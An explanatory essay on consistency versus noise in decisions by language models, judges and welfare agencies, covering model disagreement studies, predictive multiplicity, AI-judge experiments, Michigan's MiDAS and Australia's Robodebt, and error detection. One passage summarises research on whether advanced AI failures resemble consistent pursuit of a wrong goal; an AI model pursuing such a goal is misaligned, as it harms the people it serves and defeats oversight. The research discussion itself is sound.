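*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether different models agree on which requirements a fixed check can settle, such as keeping logs for twenty-four months, and which need judgment, such as making adequate disclosures. Software that enforces rules on AI agents has to make this distinction before it can check anything. Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B sort the requirements at temperature zero, and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

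On clear cases, agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, was between 0.92 and 0.99. On 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and the guidance of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classed 41 of these requirements as checkable, compared with 145 for Llama.

Much of this gap resembles level noise among judges, because the models differ in how readily they class something as checkable. Four of the six pairs reached at least 78% of the highest kappa possible given how often each model used that label. But the models' order of strictness changed from one set of rules to another. GPT-4o wrongly classed as checkable only 1% of the judgment calls in the regulatory text, the lowest rate of the four models, but 71% of those in a set of rules for an AI agent, the highest. A company therefore could not solve the problem by picking the most cautious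 model.

Individual models were also inconsistent. When Rhodes reworded borderline requirements with a fixed template that kept their meaning, Opus changed 33% of its labels and GPT-4o changed 44%, compared with 5% and 7% on control items. Rhodes takes this as evidence that the disagreement is not just a sensible response to ambiguous rules. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small change of wording would be most likely to change a model's label when the rule is ambiguous. More detailed instructions raised kappa on the regulatory text to between 0.55 and 0.69, but the labels were no more accurate when judged against the study's reference answers. Those answers also came from a language model, although agreement was similarly low on 53 FINRA rules that a person had sorted.

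### How much of the error is variance?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails at a task fails in the same way each time. They were concerned with safety, since a powerful system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would be dangerous in a different way from one that behaved erratically. They used the formula from judgment research, error = bias² + variance, but measured variance across repeated runs of one model on the same task. Their main measure, "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model's errors are the same on every run and 1 if all of the error comes from variation between runs.

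For the coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automated tests a model's program passed and took the squared distance from a perfect result as the error. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, its average squared error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)², and its variance is p(1 − p). The measure is the variance divided by the error, which equals p. The model therefore scores 0.9 on a test it passes nine times in ten, and 0.1 on a test it passes once in ten. Because the measure reflects whether failures are flukes, a model that hardly ever fails can still score high.

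The study covered several kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of difficult science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes problems in real software
- questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to AI safety
- an artificial task in which small models learned to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function

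The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally running each question at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

The clearest result was that, across questions, error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning, the text they write while working towards an answer. In the coding tasks, it also rose with the number of actions. The link with reasoning length also appeared within single questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it, although models do reason longer about harder questions. When the researchers split each question's runs at the median reasoning length, the longer runs had substantially higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

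Unlike this natural variation, a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging helped more. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again.

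The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, and this trend was noisy. In the artificial task, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The researchers concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

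Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, replied that the measure can give misleading results. They reanalysed the multiple-choice data behind the findings on size. Error-incoherence is approximately (1 − m)/(1 − g), where m is the share of runs that give the model's most common answer and g is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the score is about 1, however rarely the model errs. Two models that each give the same answer eight times out of nine are equally consistent, but the score is 1.000 if that answer is correct and 0.125 if it is wrong and the remaining answer is correct.

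As a model improves, it gets fewer questions wrong on every run, and its error-incoherence can rise even if its answers vary less. Graham and colleagues therefore tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two runs disagree and how often a run departs from the model's usual answer. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

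So the original results on size are poor evidence that larger models are less consistent. Both sets of figures can be correct, because a larger model may vary less overall while variation accounts for more of its remaining error. The finding about reasoning length is stronger. Graham and colleagues did not retest it, but the comparison within questions already held accuracy roughly constant, so improving accuracy can't easily explain it.

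Graham and colleagues also ran a test of their own, with 175 short questions chosen so that a sensible respondent would have little excuse for contradicting itself. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. On average the models held about 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means complete consistency. (The figure comes from the entropy of the groups, so a position that appears in only one or two answers adds little.)

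An average like that can hide occasional contradictions. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model, so even the most consistent model contradicted itself at least once on about one question in seventeen. The questions were short, and the models had no tools and mostly used little or no reasoning. Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter under nearly the opposite conditions. Together, the two studies suggest that leading models are very consistent on short, clear questions and less so on long, difficult tasks.

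### When equally accurate models disagree

None of this variation affects a scoring model such as RisCanvi, but the model itself could easily have been different. Equally accurate models can disagree about many individuals even when their overall accuracy is high, which is called predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each right about 80% of people could disagree about no one, if they make the same mistakes, or about as many as 40% of people, if their mistakes never overlap.

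*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) trained 101 models of the same kind on COMPAS, a much-studied dataset of American criminal defendants, using a different random resample of the data for each model. For about 20% of the people tested, the models split roughly evenly on whether the person would reoffend. For any of these people, a court using just one of the models would see a definite prediction, with no sign that a model trained on another resample might well have predicted the opposite.

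Whether this affects real decisions depends on how people use the score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission with similar overall accuracy. Both used the same kinds of information, but they were trained on slightly different past data. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each of 19,545 applications, and the researchers chose at random which model supplied each score.

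The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. Yet Lee and colleagues found that showing admissions officers the higher of the two scores did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the scores were far apart. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and other material, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. This is good evidence that people can keep a model's arbitrariness from affecting the final decision, but it is much weaker evidence about a lender whose software rejects everyone below a threshold.

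Multiplicity is not always severe. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of about 17,500 releases from Catalan prisons and found many models that predicted with similar accuracy. The models often had quite different weights, but they agreed about individual inmates far more than in the theoretical worst case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of 1,500 models trained on medical images, found that larger models disagreed less when the extra size also made them more accurate. Disagreement also fell when several models voted and abstained in doubtful cases.

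A single model's output does not show whose results might differ under a similarly accurate model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that suppliers compare the model with such alternatives and report how much the predictions for each person conflict. An agency could then have someone look more closely at the repeatable answers that depended on the choice of model.

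## Does fairness require the same answer every time?

The error formula treats variation as an accuracy problem. Lawyers more often object to variation as unfair, on the principle that a court should treat like cases alike and different cases differently. The principle goes back to Aristotle, and it applies even when nobody knows the right answer. If four years and six years are both defensible sentences for a fraud, two identical offenders who get four and six still have grounds to complain.

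Consistency is appealing partly because it treats people equally. If two people commit the same act and a court fines only one, any reason it gives for the fine also applies to the other person. Consistency also lets people plan, since a company that knows how courts read a contract clause can decide whether to sign it. And it lets people check a judge's reasons. If a judge rejects a claim for missing the deadline, anyone can look up whether other late claims failed too. American courts can strike down an agency's decision if it departs from the agency's past practice without explanation.

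Judges take the principle seriously enough to reach results they dislike. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* (2025), Cynthia Norton, a chief bankruptcy judge in Missouri, explains that she follows binding decisions on student loans even when she thinks the outcome is bad. She may say so in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. The current borrower still loses, but if the rule changes, the new one will apply to everyone.

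### Which cases are alike?

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the principle of treating like cases alike is incomplete until somebody decides which resemblances matter, because any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. Peter Westen argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that once we know which facts matter and what follows from them, we can decide each case on its own, and comparing it with others adds nothing. That seems too strong, because the two fraud offenders have a complaint only when we compare them. But Westen is right that we can't learn from the comparison which facts matter.

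Suppose a benefits office stops payments to anyone who misses an appointment without notice. In one month 1,000 people do so, of whom 900 forgot and 100 were in hospital. The office's database has no field for hospital stays, so its software stops all 1,000 payments. The software would pass any consistency test run on the office's records, where the cases look identical, but it treats the 100 people who were too ill to come as if they had forgotten.

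Now suppose caseworkers phone everyone instead. They correctly excuse 80 of the 100 hospital patients, but they also believe the stories of 90 people who just forgot. The caseworkers make 110 mistakes and the software makes 100, so the software is more accurate as well as more consistent. But the software wrongly stops payments to 100 people who were ill, while the caseworkers do this to only 20. The caseworkers wrongly stop 80 fewer payments and wrongly continue 90 more, so they do less harm if wrongly stopping a payment is more than 1.125 times (90 ÷ 80) as bad as wrongly continuing one.

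The office could do better than either by adding a field for hospital stays. The software's decisions about these 1,000 people would then be both consistent and correct. Next month, though, someone may miss an appointment because of a flood or a death in the family, and no form can list every good excuse in advance.

### A war-crimes appeal and a car accident

In two experiments, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago compared language models with federal judges on this question, using cases that other researchers had already given to judges.

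In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly altered version of a real war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge saw one of four versions, which varied in whether a past decision supported the lower court's ruling and whether the file made the defendant look sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the decisions were strongly associated with how sympathetic the defendant looked. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite law schools and found that the students followed the precedent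 and ignored how sympathetic the defendant looked.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which behaved like the students. According to Tech.co's *Study*, it followed precedent in more than 90% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the students. The researchers tried to make it act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. But it would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

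This comparison has limited evidence about judges, because only about eight of the 31 saw each of the four versions. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight.

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a claim for damages from a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. Half the judges were told to sit as a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This rule leaves little room for judgment. The others sat as a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Lawyers call this a standard, because the judge has to weigh several factors. The researchers also varied which party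 looked more sympathetic.

Klerman and Spamann report that judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the Wyoming rule but less than half the time under the South Dakota standard, where guessing between Kansas and Nebraska would have been right half the time. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023) on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, they explain that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to use the older place-of-accident rule instead. The judges also leaned towards plaintiffs, and many awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. Some of the apparent inconsistency was therefore a tendency that many judges shared, which is closer to bias than to noise.

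Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in every test, under both the rule and the standard. Posner described the result in a lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026), adding that some of the human judges had also made factual mistakes.

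### Errors or discretion?

If a judge's job is to apply the law, the models did better. In the war-crimes appeal, a defendant had worse prospects if the file made him look bad, even though his legal position was the same. In the car-accident case, a plaintiff could lose or gain a large sum because a judge applied the wrong state's law. Kahneman and his co-authors would count such results as error, and most losing parties would probably agree.

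Posner and Saran, by contrast, call the judges' apparent weakness a strength in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad moral or social outcome. *Silicon Formalism* scores every departure from the law as an error, but concedes that a judge who applies a standard may be using discretion that the standard was meant to give her.

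They also argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like a student and professionals are better judges than students. Some readers will doubt that much follows from this, and they have a point, since experienced judges may be better than students at most things and still have picked up a bad habit.

 The argument needs separate evidence that the judges' departures improved their decisions, and neither experiment was designed to provide it.

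The discretion reading also fits the war-crimes appeal better than the car-accident case. A judge who bends the law to do justice should bend it more often for the more sympathetic party. That is roughly what happened in the war-crimes appeal, but Klerman and Spamann found no such effect in the car-accident case, which had about twice as many judges. The awards of full compensation may reflect a belief that injured people should recover all their losses. If so, the judges were overriding a limit set by a legislature, and a defendant could fairly ask what entitled them to do that.

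Sympathy moved the judges in a common direction, so it was not simply noise. It was either a prejudice or a sound moral response, depending on whether a defendant's character should count in an appeal. Neither the like-cases principle nor even a perfect record of judges' reactions could settle that question.

Telling a model to weigh law against justice may not make it balance the two. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six sets of short hypothetical cases and about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. People tended to balance the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less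 rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied much less. Newer models may balance law and justice better, but GPT-5's perfect score in the car-accident case points towards more formalism.

### The argument from predictability

Jack Kieffaber, a lawyer, thinks many American judges should want a machine that only applies the text of the law. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (2025), he imagines a new country where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI applies them. Before doing something, a citizen can describe it to Judge.AI and learn whether it is legal. If a prosecutor later charges her over it, the model must give the same answer.

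Kieffaber targets textualism, the view that judges should follow the words of a statute rather than its purpose or their own sense of justice. Textualists defend it on several grounds, including democracy and legitimacy, but Kieffaber argues that these all reduce to predictability. Since Judge.AI is more predictable than any human court, a consistent textualist has to prefer it. He argues that objections based on the separation of powers fail because that separation exists to limit human failings, and that moral objections fail because textualists claim to leave morality to the legislature.

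The argument works only if predictability is all that textualists care about, and a textualist who values democratic control could reject that premise. Kieffaber's definition of predictability also raises a problem. He wants a citizen to be able to deduce the outcome from the written law, and he says that a despot with regular habits isn't predictable in this sense, because the despot can change his mind. But nobody can deduce a language model's answer from a statute. The citizen has to ask the model, and she could ask a despot as well. Her protection comes from the promise to stand by the answer, and a human agency can make that promise too. Some tax authorities already do so by issuing binding rulings in advance.

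The promise also covers only the facts she typed in. Kieffaber tells readers to assume that Judge.AI works, but real models can change their answers when somebody rephrases a question, as the trampoline and divorce examples showed. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' legal interpretations were unstable and did not match human judgments well. GPT-5's perfect record on one well-specified question is compatible with that finding, because the experiment changed the facts of a case but not their wording.

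Kieffaber has a commercial interest in the idea. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) advertise an AI arbitrator that settles private disputes for a flat $10,000. They put the usual cost at $100,000. The lower price matters for fairness because a consistent court is of little use to people who can't afford it.

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, despite his own results. In the University of Chicago Law School's account of his lecture, he says that a model gives plausible legal reasons, but these may not be what led to its decision. If they aren't, the public can check that its decisions are consistent without learning why it made them. Judges have a similar problem. Posner thinks that models learn the "official story" in published opinions, which often differs from how judges actually decide. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and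 Cox (2026) discuss Courtney Cox's argument that human judges also struggle to explain themselves when they are unsure what they ought to do. So a demand for honest reasons counts against both models and judges, though a party can at least appeal against a judge's stated reasons and a higher court can reject them.

### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that decision-makers should not presume that a rule suits a particular person merely because it is accurate on average. Before applying it, they should take reasonable care to rule out the possibility that the person is an exception, and they should take more care when a mistake would do more harm.

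They propose considering three things: how far the rule takes account of the individual's circumstances, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm could follow. In the benefits example, the software's rule takes little account of individual circumstances, it can't distinguish illness from forgetfulness, and a claimant might lose her home without the payment, so the office should phone her before stopping it. If the penalty were only a reminder letter, the office could send it without calling.

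The office can still treat like cases alike if it offers everyone the same review on the same conditions. But if claimants have to ask for a review, those with lawyers or confident manners will ask more often, and the reviewers will disagree with one another as the judges did. The office would bring back some noise to catch people its form can't describe. To limit that noise, it could require written reasons for each exception and turn common reasons into new fields on the form.

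### Whether people accept it

Courts have started to use these systems before settling such questions. Zhang and Xu (2025) report in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that the Intermediate Court in Shenzhen, China, uses language models in handling almost all its civil and commercial cases. They also collected surveys from several countries. About 70% of the public favored AI in supporting roles, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions. Among American judges, 9% thought courts should use language models. In an experiment with 1,800 participants, people preferred judges who relied only on their own expertise.

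People's acceptance of AI seems to depend heavily on the job it does. *The Rule of Law or Robots* reports a nationally representative survey in Kenya, in which people thought it no less legitimate for a judge to use computer-generated legal research than to use a human assistant's, though in both cases the judge still made the decision.

Zhang and Xu conclude that consistency itself puts people off, because it seems mechanical and ignores the particulars of a case. Their figures don't establish this. Someone who distrusts an AI judge may worry about invented citations, hidden bias or having nobody to hold responsible, and might welcome consistency from a human court. A better test would show people two equally accurate systems, one consistent and one variable, and ask which they would rather be judged by. Public trust matters to courts anyway, because they depend on people obeying rulings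 they dislike, but a popular procedure can still be unfair.

### Decisions that should be uniform

The fairness argument is strongest where people already agree on which facts matter and a court or agency can record them reliably. Examples include whether an appeal arrived on time, how much interest is due on a late payment, and the Wyoming rule. If a quarter of judges get that rule wrong, the parties who lose as a result have a real grievance, and a model that checks the judge's answer would help them. Posner and Saran, in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, doubt that many cases call for such strict application. They may be right about the appeals that reach federal judges, but benefits offices and tax agencies handle many such routine questions.

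The argument is much weaker for standards such as "reasonable care" or "the best interests of the child". Legislators often use a standard because they can't list the relevant facts in advance. A single model would answer these questions uniformly by applying the same view of what matters in every case, just as a uniform sentencing rule has to adopt one philosophy of punishment. Here fairness supports a uniform procedure, in which decision-makers consider the same factors, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and write reasons that an appeal court can compare across cases. When several people have equally good claims to one place, fairness may even support a lottery, which gives them equal chances but different results.

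## What happens when a consistent rule is wrong?

Giving everyone the same answer does little good if the answer is wrong. In the earlier insurer example, the noiseless rule (bias 15) still had a lower mean squared error on a single claim than the claims adjusters (bias 5, noise 20, all in thousands of dollars), at 225 against 425. But for the average of many claims, the adjusters have the smaller error.

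### One claim or a hundred

Suppose the adjusters value 100 different claims, and their deviations are independent. Some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel:

squared error of the average = bias² + noise²/100

This is 25 + 400/100 = 29 for the adjusters but still 225 for the rule, because an error that is the same on every claim doesn't cancel. The two methods tie at two claims, where 25 + 400/2 = 225, and the adjusters have the smaller error with three or more. If both tend to overpay, the rule will overpay by $1.5 million on 100 claims and the adjusters by about $500,000, give or take $200,000.

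None of the 100 valuations has become more accurate. The average is the right thing to measure when opposite mistakes can offset each other, as when the insurer decides how much money to reserve for all its claims. When they can't, the accuracy of each case matters. A claimant who receives $20,000 too little gains nothing when another claimant is overpaid, and an offender who serves two extra years is no better off because someone else was released early.

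Some people also face the same kind of decision repeatedly. If an agency reassesses a disabled man's care hours every year, different assessors will give him too few hours in some years and enough in others, but a rule that underrates his condition will give him too few every year.

The calculation assumes that the adjusters' deviations are independent. If shared training gives those deviations a correlation of 0.1, the adjusters' squared error on the average of 100 claims rises from 29 to about 69. It would reach the rule's 225 at a correlation of about 0.5.

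### Two systems that averaged people's incomes

Michigan and Australia both made errors by applying a correct average to individual weeks or fortnights, for which it was often wrong.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for benefit fraud. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system's "income-spreading" formula divided a claimant's income for a quarter evenly among the weeks, even if she had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Her income is $6,500, which the formula spreads as $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so she seems to have hidden $500 in each week of her claim.

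Over the quarter the errors cancel exactly, since the formula understates her income by $800 in five weeks and overstates it by $500 in eight. But the agency looked for fraud in the weeks when people claimed benefits, which tend to be the weeks when they earned little, so the errors that affected its decisions mostly hurt claimants.

A mismatch set off a series of automatic steps, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The software sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The agency then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If she didn't pay, it could take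 the money from her tax refunds and wages.

In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sent Grant Bauserman notices saying that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund. In September 2015, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it then returned the money (*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

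When the agency later reviewed its findings, it first checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. By August it had reviewed 62,784 cases in all, and Michigan Public's *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle “a drop in the bucket”* (2017) puts the number of false accusations at about 44,000.

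A reversal did not always mean that the agency had established the claimant's innocence. In 72% of the reversals reported in May, it had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. It dropped these cases unless the employer provided week-by-week wage figures, and employers often didn't cooperate. Some of these claimants may have committed fraud, but the agency had no good evidence that they did.

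Australia's Robodebt scheme was larger. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator APRA. It too relied heavily on income averaging, spreading the earnings in tax records evenly over fortnights. The Senate inquiry report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Catherine Holmes, who led the later public inquiry, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

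### Uniformity, speed, review and law

These cases are often cited to show what goes wrong when software replaces officials, but uniformity caused only part of the harm. Every decision based on the formula repeated the same mistake about people with uneven earnings, whereas officials with their own habits would have varied more. A consulting firm that advised Michigan complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive, so some claimants had probably benefited from an official's doubts before MiDAS. But that kind of luck is a weak safeguard. Applying the formula to a random half of the claimants would have halved the false accusations without making the remaining ones any better founded.

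Because the system worked quickly, it affected more people before anyone stopped it. The District Court noted that cases in one claimant's file went from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The 20,965 baseless findings in the first review alone average about 950 for each month the system ran. An office applying the same formula by hand would have made the same mistake, but it would have affected fewer people.

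The lack of review let false findings stand. The consultants had recommended that the software only propose decisions for an examiner to check, but the agency let it issue them itself. The reversal rate was 47.5% where staff had taken part and 93% where they had not, which suggests that people caught some of the errors. This is weak evidence, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and they used the same decision charts as the software.

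Claimants had a right to appeal. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money. But a right to appeal is of little use to people who don't know they have been accused, and the agency had posted some notices to online accounts that people stopped checking once their benefits ended. *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017) reports that the final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people, none of whom had appealed.

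The legal faults did not depend on the software's consistency. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. A clerk who averaged incomes by hand and treated the result as proof of a debt would have had the same legal problem. In Michigan, a statute set the size of the penalties.

Robodebt also did harm by being inconsistent, and more consistency would have protected some vulnerable people. Staff were supposed to exclude these people or give them more help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that staff applied the markers for vulnerability unevenly and that the markers often lapsed.

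### Why repeated errors are hard to notice

When two caseworkers disagree about a claim, their manager can see that something is wrong. A program that gives the same wrong answer every time provides no such warning, and staff who check it against the same rules will agree with it. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who directed the Michigan agency from 2014, testified that apart from an occasional hiccup MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". That may well have been true, but MiDAS treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as fraud, so claimants who never saw the questionnaire looked like fraud cases it had caught.

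Engineers who look for mistakes in language models have a similar problem. They often ask a model the same question several times and distrust the answer if it varies, but this misses mistakes that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took each model's answer at temperature zero and then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if the answers varied in meaning.

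They tested four families of detection method. Probability methods flag answers whose words the model gave a low probability. Prompting methods ask the model whether its answer is true. Consistency methods measure how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. Probes are small classifiers trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions. A score is the chance that the method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

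| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe using a second model as well | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The consistency method fails almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors with no variation for it to detect. It scores below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary, and it can then rate a self-consistent error as safer than a correct answer. The decline in the other three methods is more informative, because it shows that even the model's internal activity contained less evidence of an error when the model was consistently wrong.

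Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. So as the models improved, a growing share of their remaining mistakes were ones that repeating the question can't expose. These were 2024 models answering trivia and science questions, and the pattern may not hold for newer models or longer tasks. In the artificial task of Hägele and colleagues, for instance, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Factual questions may be different because larger models can learn a popular misconception just as firmly as small ones. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data as a possible cause, but didn't test it.

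The last row of the table shows that using a second model helped. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, so a second model could often provide the disagreement missing from the first model's own answers.

### What a lender never learns about the people it rejects

An organisation can also look for errors by comparing its decisions with what happened later, but a fixed rule leaves a gap in that evidence. A lender that rejects everyone with a credit score below 620 learns which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether an applicant at 610 would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If people just below the line are good risks, the lender's records won't show it, and retraining a model on those records won't help.

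Inconsistent officials fill part of the gap by accident, because a lenient loan officer sometimes accepts an applicant who scored 610. The New York bail study relied on such inconsistency, because it compared lenient judges with strict ones. Some of the best evidence that a model can outperform judges therefore exists only because the judges disagreed. If a court replaced them all with one fixed rule, nobody could repeat the comparison on later cases.

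A firm can also collect such evidence deliberately, which computer scientists call exploration. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the basis of their résumés, and the company hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Using these records, the researchers worked out whom two algorithms would have interviewed instead. The standard algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

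score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B is larger for applicants whose backgrounds are unusual in the model's data. For a single rare trait, such as a theatre degree, B is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of people in the data who have it. If the data include 10 theatre graduates, the bonus for the next one is about 0.62, and once there are 40 it is about 0.31. The firm therefore favours unfamiliar applicants, but by less as results come in.

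The formula involves no chance, so two identical applicants in the same round get the same score, though a third who applies six months later may get a different one. A firm that explores in this way gives up some consistency over time, but it doesn't have to select applicants at random.

| | Recruiters | Standard algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |
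| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women interviewed | 34% | 41% | 38% |

The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had screened out weak candidates for reasons missing from the data. Because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, the researchers could check this by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. The applicants whom strict recruiters chose to interview were no more likely to be hired than those whom lenient recruiters chose, so the recruiters don't seem to have had much useful private information. "Hired" still means that the company's own interviewers approved, and they may have been biased too.

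The standard algorithm did so much better than the recruiters that a firm could reasonably have settled for it. But it would have interviewed fewer than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did, so it would have collected little evidence about whether it was underrating them. The exploring algorithm chose many more of them, and their share did not fall as results came in, which suggests they were doing well enough to justify the interviews. Its estimated hiring rate over the whole period was lower than the standard algorithm's, perhaps because exploring hurts results early on, but by the end the two were about equal.

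The real data covered only 16 months, and neither algorithm visibly learned from them. To test learning, the researchers simulated a change in which Black applicants became steadily stronger during 2018, until the company would hire every one it interviewed. The exploring algorithm soon began selecting more of them. The standard algorithm did too, but much more slowly, because it interviewed so few Black applicants that it had little data on the change. When the researchers made a minority group weaker instead, the exploring algorithm sharply reduced the number it selected from that group. The simulated changes were extreme, so they show how the algorithms learn but not how much a real firm would gain.

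Exploration also does less harm in some settings than in others. An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours of employees' time, whereas a lender loses money on a bad loan, and a court that releases a dangerous defendant puts other people at risk.

### Correcting a rule in one place

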